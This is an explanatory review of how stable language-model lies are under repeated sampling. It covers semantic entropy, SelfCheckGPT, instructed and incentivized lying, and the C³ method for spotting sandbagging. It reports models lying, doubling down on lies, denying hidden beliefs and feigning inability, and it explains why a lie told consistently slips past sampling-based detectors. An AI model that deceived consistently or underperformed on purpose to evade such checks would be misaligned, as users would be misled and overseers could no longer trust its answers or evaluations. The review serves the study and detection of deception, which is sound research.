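# How stable are instructed and incentivized lies when a language model is sampled repeatedly?

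## What does it mean for a model's lie to be stable?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. Its output is partly random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers use this randomness to test for false output. They ask a model the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree. They assume that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, but will make up answers that vary if it hasn't learned the fact. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for the capital of France. Three replies of Paris suggest that the model knows the answer, while Naples, Rome and Berlin suggest that it is making one up.

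Lies may not fit that assumption. A model may give a false answer because it was instructed to, or because honesty would disadvantage its assigned role, even though it would answer truthfully if asked plainly. That false answer might vary between samples, as a guess does, or stay the same, as a known fact does. Calling a lie "stable" could mean that the model lies nearly every time, that its lies all have the same content, or that it maintains a lie when questioned. A lie can be stable in one of these senses but not the others, and repeated sampling does not measure all three.

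### How a model samples text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, a token with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already likely, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

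Even at temperature 0, the output can change. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to servers processing many users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds up rounded numbers, and the resulting small differences can change which token scores highest. Some providers also no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user sends. Experimenters can still sample such a model repeatedly, but only at the level of randomness the provider has chosen.

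A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model's operator places before the conversation. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary one, which told the model to answer questions in English and to write nothing but the answer. The question followed in the user's message. The probabilities of the reply depend on both the system prompt and the user's message. Experiments on lying often put the instruction to deceive, or the role that makes deceit useful, in the system prompt, where the person asking the question would not normally see it.

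### Telling a lie from an error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives four conditions for lying under the traditional definition: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false, and a speaker who sincerely repeats a falsehood is not lying. The encyclopedia uses a story by Sartre as a test case. A prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is untrue. Under the traditional definition he lied, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

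Applying this to a language model requires a stand-in for belief. The usual method is belief elicitation, in which the experimenter asks the same question neutrally, with no instruction or incentive to lie, and treats the answer as the model's belief. A lie is then a statement that contradicts that answer and is made so that the listener will believe it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally has made an error. If it answers Canberra when asked neutrally but Sydney when playing a part, the second answer may be a lie.

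Researchers disagree about whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, do not require it. They count an incorrect output as a lie if and only if the model can give the correct answer when told to be truthful. *Telling FIBS* (2026) similarly looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, whatever their purpose. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour, and counts concealment as well as false statements. Leaving intention out makes measurement easier, since nobody can observe a model's intention directly, but it also counts fiction and play-acting as lies. According to the encyclopedia, an actor who delivers an untrue line without wanting the audience to believe it is not lying. In most experiments, the scenario supplies a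 listener and a purpose, so the experimenter only has to check for the contradiction.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the correct variant of a protein in one sample and a neighbouring variant in the next. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, and from lies a model tells in pursuit of a reward. They did not design their method to detect either of these.

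An instructed lie is one that the prompt explicitly asks for. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to answer in one word and to lie or deceive the user, then asked it for the capital of Australia. It answered Melbourne. An incentivized lie is one that nobody asks for, told when honesty would disadvantage the model or the role it is playing. The same researchers had a model play a salesperson in a three-round conversation with a simulated buyer about a product with known strengths and defects. A salesperson determined to make the sale has a reason to deny the defects even without being told to.

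Instructed lies do not always fit the traditional definition well. Someone who types "tell a lie" and reads the reply is not deceived, so the reply resembles a performance. The definition fits better when the instruction is in the system prompt and another person asks the question. The difference is small for measuring stability, because in either setting one can count how often an answer contradicts the neutral answer and check how far the contradictions agree. It matters more when applying results from instructed lies to incentivized ones, because an instruction tells the model to say something false, while an incentive leaves it free to answer honestly, evade the question or choose among falsehoods.

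### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers have to be compared by meaning to see whether they agree, because even a true answer can be worded in different ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in *Semantic Uncertainty* and illustrated it with a small example. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives three answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", their entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy of the wordings is still 0.94, but merging the two that mean the same thing leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

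The procedure starts by drawing k answers to one prompt, changing nothing but the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten, at temperature 1. The answers then go into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. A language model makes this judgment, and it reads the answers together with the question, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing. The software takes the answers one by one, compares each with a member of every existing group, and opens a new group when it finds no match. Finally it takes the share p of the answers in each group and computes

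H = −Σ p ln p

summing over the groups. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If all answers fall into one group, H is 0. Two equal groups give ln 2, or 0.69, and ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30. Ten answers of which seven say Sydney, two say Melbourne and one says Canberra come to 0.80.

This is the "discrete" version, which counts every sampled answer equally. The original version weights answers by the probabilities the model assigned to their tokens. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. The discrete version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on commercial models that return only text.

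Entropy depends on how answers are grouped by meaning, and the grouping can be wrong. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 short factual answers by hand and found that their automatic judge was right about whether answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Even on short answers, the judge can be too strict. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, it separated answers giving a full date from answers giving only the year, and so reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. Grouping is harder for lies, which can be much longer. If a model blames a late delivery on bad weather ten times and invents a different storm each time, it has told one lie if the answers are grouped by central claim and ten if they are grouped by details. Grouping methods also vary. Datta and colleagues turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning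 and group answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. Entropies from papers that group differently are therefore hard to compare, especially when the answers are lies rather than trivia.

### How often a model lies and whether the lies agree

For a prompt that produces lies, semantic entropy mixes two quantities that are worth separating. The lie rate, q, is the share of samples from one prompt that are lies. The lie-content entropy, H_L, is the entropy of the lies alone.

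Suppose that all honest answers mean the same and so form one group. That group has the share 1 − q. If a fraction rᵢ of the lies has content i, then that lie's share of all the samples is q·rᵢ, and the entropy is

H = −(1 − q) ln(1 − q) − Σ q·rᵢ ln(q·rᵢ)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so ln(q·rᵢ) = ln q + ln rᵢ. The fractions rᵢ add up to 1, which lets the terms in ln q collapse into a single −q ln q. What remains is

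H = h(q) + q·H_L

where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a two-way choice, here between lying and being honest. It is 0 when the model always lies or never does, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the model lies half the time. The term q·H_L adds the disagreement among the lies, scaled down because only a fraction q of the samples are lies.

Suppose a model is told to name a wrong capital of Australia. When Huan and colleagues read the intermediate predictions inside their model, New York, Sydney and Perth appeared as candidates before the model output Melbourne, so several cities could plausibly compete. To use invented numbers, suppose the model obeys in 90% of samples and otherwise says Canberra, and that its lies are Sydney with probability 0.8, Melbourne with 0.15 and Perth with 0.05. The three terms of H_L are 0.18, 0.28 and 0.15, which sum to 0.61 nats. With q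 = 0.9, h(q) is 0.33, and H = 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.88. That is nearly as much spread as in the Paris, Rome and London example, so a detector that looks for disagreement between samples would find some.

The entropy is lower when only one lie is possible. A model that lies about having read a file can only say no, so H_L is 0 and H depends only on q. If the prompt supplies a cover story and the model always uses it, the answer doesn't vary at all.

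| Case | Lie rate q | H_L | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer every time | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Wrong capital, three cities in use | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| False denial in half the samples | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| False denial in most samples | 0.9 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Supplied cover story, always used | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows have the same entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, but it doesn't indicate which group of answers is true.

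Questions with only two possible answers need an extra check, because a model that prefers one answer can appear to be lying consistently. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, tried many prompts to make LLaMA-2-70b-chat lie about whether statements were true or false. Their best prompts reliably made it give the wrong answer to both true and false statements. Others mostly pushed it towards answering "False" whatever the statement was. Repeatedly sampling a model with that habit on one true statement would suggest a perfectly stable lie, even though the model would answer false statements correctly. The researchers could tell the difference because they scored true and false statements separately.

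An open question can be answered with many different lies, and there is some evidence that models spread their probability across them. Dombrowski and Corlouer compared the probabilities a 7-billion-parameter model gave to the next token when told to lie and when told to tell the truth. The probabilities were more spread out under the instruction to lie. They suggest this may be because a statement has more false completions than true ones. They found the same pattern in two Llama models, but it was much weaker on a set of questions where the models were less sure of the truth. These are entropies of single tokens, mostly read from the inner layers of small models, and the analysis was exploratory. The results are a reason to expect H_L to be above zero for open questions, but they don't show how large it is.

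The formula assumes that honest answers agree. Under pressure, however, one reply may admit the truth, another may decline to comment, and a third may change the subject. Ren and colleagues saw models evade often enough to record evasion as a separate outcome. When the replies that are not lies differ, the entropy gains a further term, (1 − q) times the entropy of those replies, and H can be high even if the lie never varies. H_L therefore has to be computed from the lies alone, because H by itself cannot show that the lies differ for such a prompt.

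All of these numbers depend on the sampling temperature. If each answer in the Australian example is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the four probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The lie rate then rises from 0.90 to 0.98, H_L drops from 0.61 to 0.17, and H drops from 0.88 to 0.26. At temperature 0, every sampled answer is Sydney. The model and its instructions are the same in each case, so a claim that a lie recurs means little unless the temperature is known.

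Published lie rates are usually not q. Huan and colleagues define the probability of lying as one minus the probability of a true answer under an intention to lie, and average it over a set of questions. Ren and colleagues report the proportion of their test cases in which a model lies. A rate of 90% over a hundred questions could come from a model that lies nine times in ten on every question, or from one that always lies on ninety questions and never on the other ten. Resampling the second model would never turn a lie into the truth. Telling the two models apart requires several samples of each question, because their averages are the same.

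### What a handful of samples can show

Sampling costs money, and according to Kossen and colleagues the methods that rely on it typically draw between five and ten answers. With so few samples, a frequent lie tends to look more stable than it is. If a model tells one particular lie 90% of the time and the truth otherwise, the chance that five samples all contain the lie is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The estimated entropy is then 0, although the true value is 0.33. In another third of batches the truth appears once and the estimate is 0.50. The average estimate over many batches is about 0.22. Ten samples reduce the chance of a uniform batch to 35%, and an experimenter needs 29 to be 95% sure of seeing the truth at least once.

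A model that tells a particular lie only 55% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of telling it in five samples out of five. For ten samples out of ten, the same chance corresponds to a rate of 74%. Getting the same lie in all five samples is therefore weak evidence that the model would repeat it in the next twenty, unless the pattern holds across many questions.

Variety among the lies helps the detector. In the Australian example, Sydney makes up 72% of all samples, so the chance of drawing it five times in a row is only 19%. A detector with five samples would usually notice some disagreement. Identifying the correct answer is harder, because the disagreement could be between Sydney and Melbourne, with no sample saying Canberra.

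Sampling software can also prevent the true answer from ever being sampled. Farquhar and colleagues use a common setting that keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 90%, then discards the rest before drawing. If the answer is one token and the lie has a probability above 0.9, only the lie is left. The model would then repeat it in every sample, even though it gave the truth some probability.

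### Four ways of asking again

A lie is persistent if the model keeps it up in later turns of the same conversation. Resampling cannot show this because it always starts from the same text. In a sample dialogue from Pacchiardi and colleagues' *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), a model says that the capital of France is Madrid, then says yes when asked whether that sounds correct. The lie persists but does not spread to the next topic. When asked for the capital of Germany, the model correctly answers Berlin.

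Persistence is independent of the lie rate and of the lie-content entropy. A model could pick its false capital almost at random, which gives high entropy across fresh samples, and then defend that pick firmly because its earlier answer is now part of its context. Another model could name Sydney in every fresh sample, which gives low entropy, but abandon the lie when first asked "are you sure?".

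"Asking again" can mean several experiments, which need separate names because they change different things. Running the same prompt again, or resampling, changes only the random draw. It yields q and H_L, and it sets the baseline for any other comparison. The flip rate is the share of answers that turn from lie to truth or the reverse when the model is asked again. For two independent samples it is 2q(1 − q), or 18% at q = 0.9. In the Australian example, the two samples name different cities 45% of the time. This is higher than the flip rate because a switch from one false answer to another, such as from Sydney to Perth, is not a flip. If plain resampling would produce 18% flips, then finding 18% after an intervention does not show that the intervention had an effect.

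Rewording the prompt expresses the same instruction or pressure in different words. Each wording has its own lie rate and entropy. A model might say Sydney every time under one wording and Melbourne every time under another. The entropy would then be 0 within each wording but 0.69 for the pooled answers, if the two wordings contributed equally. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing, a kind of cross-examination, as a possible extension of semantic entropy. Rewording can also change the question. If the new wording makes the lie less useful or the instruction less clear, a more honest answer reflects that change and is little evidence of how firmly the model held the lie in the original situation.

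When a follow-up question comes in the same conversation, the model can still see its first answer, and the framing of the question matters a good deal. Ren and colleagues have one class of test cases, called "doubling down", in which the model has to confirm an initial lie while still playing its role. In a separate experiment, they step outside the role and ask the model whether its previous answer was honest. Only the doubling-down cases measure whether the model keeps up the lie while the reason for it lasts. A model that admits to a lie once the pressure is gone might still have kept it up for as long as the role required.

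Belief elicitation means asking the model again in a fresh context, with its earlier answer and the instruction or pressure to lie removed. If it then answers Canberra, that does not make the lie less stable, because the contradiction between the two answers is what makes the first one a lie. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, add two related questions when the answer is a plain yes or no, and treat the model as having no belief if its replies conflict. Without this repetition, a model that is unsure and happens to answer Canberra once and Sydney once would look the same as one that lied.

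## Why would repeated sampling miss a consistent falsehood?

Repeated sampling assumes that a model's made-up answers, or hallucinations, will vary. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) states this as a hypothesis. The paper drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and found that the entropy of the answers helped predict which questions the model got wrong. It still concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of what a model knows, because larger models often solved a programming problem in several correct ways.

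*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why invented answers might vary. A model completing "Lionel Messi is a" has probably seen a lot of text about him, so it gives "footballer" a high probability. For "John Smith is a" it has little information, so the probability spreads over many professions and each sample may name a different one.

SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of a response generated at temperature 0 with 20 more responses to the same prompt, sampled at temperature 1. In one version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. Each yes counts as 0 and each no as 1, and a high average suggests a hallucination. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in which 73% of the sentences were at least partly inaccurate. These were ordinary mistakes, and the prompts gave the model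 no reason to mislead anyone.

If a model tells the same lie in the response and in all 20 samples, the lie scores 0, the best possible score. If two of the samples are honest, the lie scores 0.1. A true statement checked against those same 20 samples would score 0.9, and the method would flag it as the likely fabrication.

These methods are still in use. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls uncertainty a natural basis for detecting hallucinations, and *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) includes both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in its audit of four detectors for small models.

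### The stated scope of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' method looks for confabulations, which are arbitrary errors. They exclude from this category consistent errors learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning or generalization, and cases "when the LLM 'lies' in pursuit of a reward". They add that the method does not directly address models that are confidently wrong because their training objectives systematically mislead the user. They think these problems have different mechanisms from confabulation, despite similar symptoms, and need separate treatment.

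Farquhar and colleagues did not test semantic entropy on lies, so their exclusion of lying only describes the method's intended scope. Their wording fits incentivized lies best and does not mention instructed ones, although they also warn more generally that the method does not help when outputs are "systematically bad". Semantic entropy may still catch some lies, since lies that vary across samples raise it.

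Farquhar and colleagues' main result is an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average covers all wrong answers to plain questions, including consistent ones, so they regard it as a lower bound on the detector's AUROC for confabulations alone.

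Press coverage was less careful to distinguish confabulations from lies. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* is about confabulations, despite its headline. In it, Jannik Kossen, one of the method's developers, compares the check to realizing that a person is prone to "inconsistent stories", which doesn't cover a liar who sticks to one story.

### Errors that do not vary

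Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that stay the same across repeated samples. For each question a model got wrong at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested how well existing detectors could separate each kind of error from correct answers, on science and trivia questions answered by four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

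| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (10 samples) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three training-free methods at detecting inconsistent errors, but it did no better than guessing on self-consistent ones.

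That second result is largely built into the experiment, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for having no variation. Suppose all of these errors have an entropy of exactly 0, as does a share *a* of the correct answers, and the other correct answers have higher entropy. A random error then has the same entropy as a random correct answer with probability *a*, and lower entropy otherwise. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is *a*/2 and cannot exceed 0.5. An AUROC of 0.45, which is typical of these tests, would result if 90% of the correct answers also showed no variation.

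The selection also makes the method look better on inconsistent errors, since the answers had to vary at least once for an error to count as inconsistent. The 0.79 from Farquhar and colleagues, who did not sort errors this way, is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Selection explains less fully why the probe and asking the model about its answer also did worse on self-consistent errors, because neither measures agreement between samples.

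The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the wrong one 80% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it gives that answer 94% of the time, and the chance that 15 samples all repeat it rises from about 4% to 40%. Some errors that count as self-consistent at the lower temperature would therefore vary at the higher one.

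The finding on model size is more informative, because the selection does not determine how many errors of each kind there are. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and in Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

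Different models rarely shared these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this to improve detection by feeding the first model's answer to a second model and adding a probe on the second model's activations.

### Misconceptions and follow-on errors

*TruthfulQA* (2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories. Models' false answers to them often mimic popular misconceptions, but the test does not select errors by their consistency. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7. Semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, and results for four models ranged from 0.55 to 0.60.

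The average entropy was 0.115 nats for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones. If one answer in a batch differs from the other four, the entropy is 0.50 nats, so in most batches of either kind all five answers must have agreed. Cho and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the misconceptions and stated them confidently.

The result applies to questions that target misconceptions, and the models in this comparison were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. On three sets of more ordinary questions, Cho and colleagues found that asking one of the models whether an answer was true worked well, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95. A model's confidence can therefore be a useful guide to its accuracy on other kinds of questions.

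*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines errors within long answers. Once a model has written a false claim, it predicts the rest of the answer from text that includes that claim. In Qwen3-8B answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the claim after an unsupported one was also unsupported 50% of the time, compared with 29% after a supported one. Chakrabarti calls this snowballing. A Claude model with web search judged which claims the evidence supported.

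Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in an answer with that of the unsupported claims directly after it. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the entropy was 28 to 34% lower for the later claims. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first claims, so the detector's signal was weaker for most of the errors compared.

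This does not show that the later claims recur when the model is sampled again. Chakrabarti took 25 fresh answers to the original prompt and sorted them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If a claim elaborates on an earlier invention, most fresh answers may not mention it. Those answers would fall into the "neither" group and produce low entropy, even if no other sample repeated the claim. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims, so it does not measure how well the detector separates them from true ones. Chakrabarti does not present it as a test of which detector works better.

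### What carries over to lies

A sampling detector receives only the answers, so it treats a lie that never varies like a self-consistent error. Since some true answers vary a little, it would on average rate the lie as more trustworthy than the truth. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) explains that entropy measures how confidently a model generates text, and that a model can confidently generate something made up. It adds that a model trained to answer "I don't know" also produces low entropy. A model that refuses in every sample would therefore look much like one that lies in every sample.

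Using more information from the same samples may not solve the problem. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines the token probabilities of all the sampled answers with their meanings, but still has difficulty identifying hallucinations that the model states with consistent confidence.

Removing the instruction or incentive to lie should make a model truthful again, whereas a model that has absorbed a misconception will probably repeat it even when asked a neutral question. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, the same 70-billion-parameter model judged over 95% of statements correctly with the best honest prompts, and often under 5% with the best lying prompts. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap. Highly capable models answered more than 70% of the neutral questions accurately, but under pressure none of the models they show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

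Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, made the contrast directly by training two versions of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model. The first learned to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared before the question and correctly otherwise. The second learned only the wrong answers. Sampling the first with the trigger and the second without it would produce the same falsehoods, but only the first answers correctly when the trigger is removed.

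A tester can sometimes distinguish a model that knowingly lies from an honest one by also asking the question in another context. Nyoma argues that no behavioural test can do this, because the visible output is the lie, but used the same comparison to choose test cases, keeping only facts that a model stated correctly when asked plainly and lied about in the other context. In a bluffing game where the models had to invent their own falsehoods, Qwen2.5-7B met both conditions on 24 of 35 facts, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on 11 of 35. Nyoma then examined the models' internal activations and did not measure whether the lies recurred.

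The frequency of consistent errors is also a poor guide to the frequency of consistent lies. A misconception is stable because training has made one false answer the most likely. A model told to lie about a fact it knows has no default false answer, though it might still settle on one if that mistake is common in its training data. Consistent errors persist in larger models, but that finding concerns questions the models got wrong when they had no reason to lie, so it does not show whether their lies would be consistent.

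A direct test would run the detectors on samples from lying models. Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no such test of semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT, for either instructed or incentivized lies. The closest study is *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which measures how deception prompts change the average entropy of individual tokens. Entropy rose in some cases and fell in others for a Qwen model, and rose for the other model tested. Because token entropy also reflects wording, these results do not show whether the lies varied in meaning.

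## Does a model told to answer falsely give the same false answer each time?

An instructed lie can vary more when the instruction allows more false answers. Some prompts specify the lie, as when Huan and colleagues told a model to describe the capital of France but to state that it is Berlin. A model told only to lie in response to an open question can pick any wrong answer.

A falsehood in the prompt can narrow a model's answers even when the model isn't told to repeat it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers in the conversation, as either the user's errors or the model's own earlier ones, and sampled 50 responses to each of 50 hard multiple-choice science questions. The wrong answers lowered the entropy of the responses. The model was making mistakes, not lying, but the result gives some reason to expect uniform lies when a prompt supplies a cover story.

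### How a model settles on a lie

Huan and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to examine how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced a one-word lie about the capital of Australia. Normally, only the output of the last of the model's 32 layers is converted into a prediction. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which token each would predict. At the question mark ending the prompt, late layers predicted Canberra, the correct answer, with an entropy of about 2. At a formatting marker shortly afterwards, the candidates were New York, Sydney and Perth, with an entropy of about 6. At the last position before the reply, the predictions converged on Melbourne.

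These readings don't show how often the model would say each city, because they come from a single pass over one prompt and later layers can override earlier predictions. Huan and colleagues also saw early predictions of the answer when the model was telling the truth, so this kind of rehearsal is not specific to lying. Measuring H_L would require sampling the reply many times and counting how often each city appears.

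Their probability of lying does not show how many different false answers a model gives, because a model that always says Melbourne scores the same as one that alternates among ten cities. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) collected a broader set of about 5,000 samples for *Did you lie?*, using 64 prompts that induce lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction and 64 that encourage honesty. Each trivia question got one reply under a lying prompt and one under an honest prompt, so this set cannot show how much the lies vary either. No study found up to December 2026 counts the different lies a model tells when someone repeats the same open question.

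The closest evidence comes from *An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, which found that next-token probabilities are more spread out when a model is told to lie. The increase in spread was larger for statements about cities than for the main set of statements. This is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that the number of available wrong answers matters, although they did not vary that number directly.

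Published examples suggest that models do not always choose an obvious mistake. *How to Catch an AI Liar* reports that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered "New York City" when told to lie about the capital of France. Few people would make that mistake by accident, so a list of common misconceptions would not have predicted it. Longer answers can vary in more ways. Huan and colleagues asked a Llama model for an untruthful answer about who Jeff Bezos is, and it described a line cook from New Orleans known for his jambalaya. Another sample could change the job, the city or the dish.

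The lie rate can also be below 1. In one of Huan and colleagues' experiments, the model was honest about 20% of the time even when explicitly told to lie. This figure is an average over prompts, so it does not give q for any single prompt.

### When the model is playing a liar

One might object that a model told to lie is only playing a liar. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a dialogue system does not literally have beliefs or intentions and so cannot itself set out to deceive anyone, though it can play a character who does. On their account, a helpful assistant is also a character, and there is no "true voice" behind it.

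Shanahan and colleagues predict that how much a false answer varies when regenerated depends on why the model gave it. A model that is making things up should give answers with widely varying meanings. A model that learned wrong information in training should repeat the same error. A model playing a deceptive character might also vary little, which would make its lies look like sincere mistakes. They did not test this prediction, which is about base models, those without further training to act as assistants.

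In their example, a dishonest car dealer talks to one buyer who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer should lie to each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know. The dealer's purpose largely determines which fact to misstate in each conversation, so the lie could be quite stable.

A bare instruction to lie provides no such purpose. In Shanahan and colleagues' other example, the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind, but a language model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, without first choosing an object. If the guesser gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object. A model told to lie about a capital may likewise have no particular city fixed until it generates the name. Role-play could therefore make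 lies more or less stable, depending on how far the role determines the false answer.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adds that a model may treat the scenario as fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from the MASK benchmark in which it plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security incident. When the president asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini said yes, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, since it seemed to be writing a story.

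Smith and colleagues also asked four Google models whether various system prompts looked like ones they would see in real use. Three of the four rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts collected from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. The researchers acknowledge that such questions may raise the suspicion they are meant to detect.

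When a model writes fiction, some parts of its reply may vary more than others. The script requires the agent to say that the documents are safe, but the model chooses the agent's posture and voice. Ten samples could contain the same false claim in ten different scenes. A method that compares whole replies would measure a lot of variation, while one that extracts only the answer to the president's question would measure none.

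A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, the false answer should be about as stable as a sincere one.

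Whether that answer counts as a lie depends on the definition. Under the usual test it does, because it contradicts what Gemini says when asked neutrally. Cooney and colleagues also require the model to know, in the context where it makes the statement, that the statement is false. They warn that some role-play prompts may not meet this condition. Their definition would exclude falsehoods the model has adopted as beliefs, which may be among the most stable, so the remaining lies could vary more than the full set of falsehoods.

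In simple instructed lies, the truth seems to remain available to the model. Llama's late layers favoured Canberra shortly before it answered Melbourne. Huan and colleagues switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. This reduced lying to about the model's ordinary error rate on questions where it had almost always lied. A model that had come to believe the capital was Melbourne would probably not return to the correct answer so easily.

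Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a belief and then checked that the models held it. One of their models assumes the user is female. When it translates a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, it uses feminine forms for the speaker and explains why in its written reasoning. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. A denial like this leaves little room for different lies, but it does not guarantee that a model will lie often. The researchers dropped one model from another family because it did not lie consistently enough to provide training data for their detectors.

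### Measuring feigned inability with C³

Researchers have tested consistency more directly for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, than for plain factual lies. In *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026), Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues introduced a method called Cross-Context Consistency, or C³. They argue that a model which really lacks a capability will be confused in the same way however a question is worded, while a capable model pretending to be weak must choose how to appear weak, and its choices will not match across wordings.

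The method needs only the model's answers. The tester writes several versions of one question and collects an answer to each. Another model converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine distance between two embeddings u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The score is the mean of these distances, and a high score suggests sandbagging.

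Suppose a tester asks in three different ways which metal is liquid at room temperature. An honest, capable model answers mercury each time and scores 0. A model that has mistakenly learned that the answer is lead gives that answer each time and also scores 0, so the method doesn't penalize honest mistakes. A model feigning ignorance might answer lead, tin and lead. If the distance between "lead" and "tin" is 0.3 (an invented figure), the three pairs of answers have distances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.2. But a model feigning ignorance also scores 0 if it answers lead every time.

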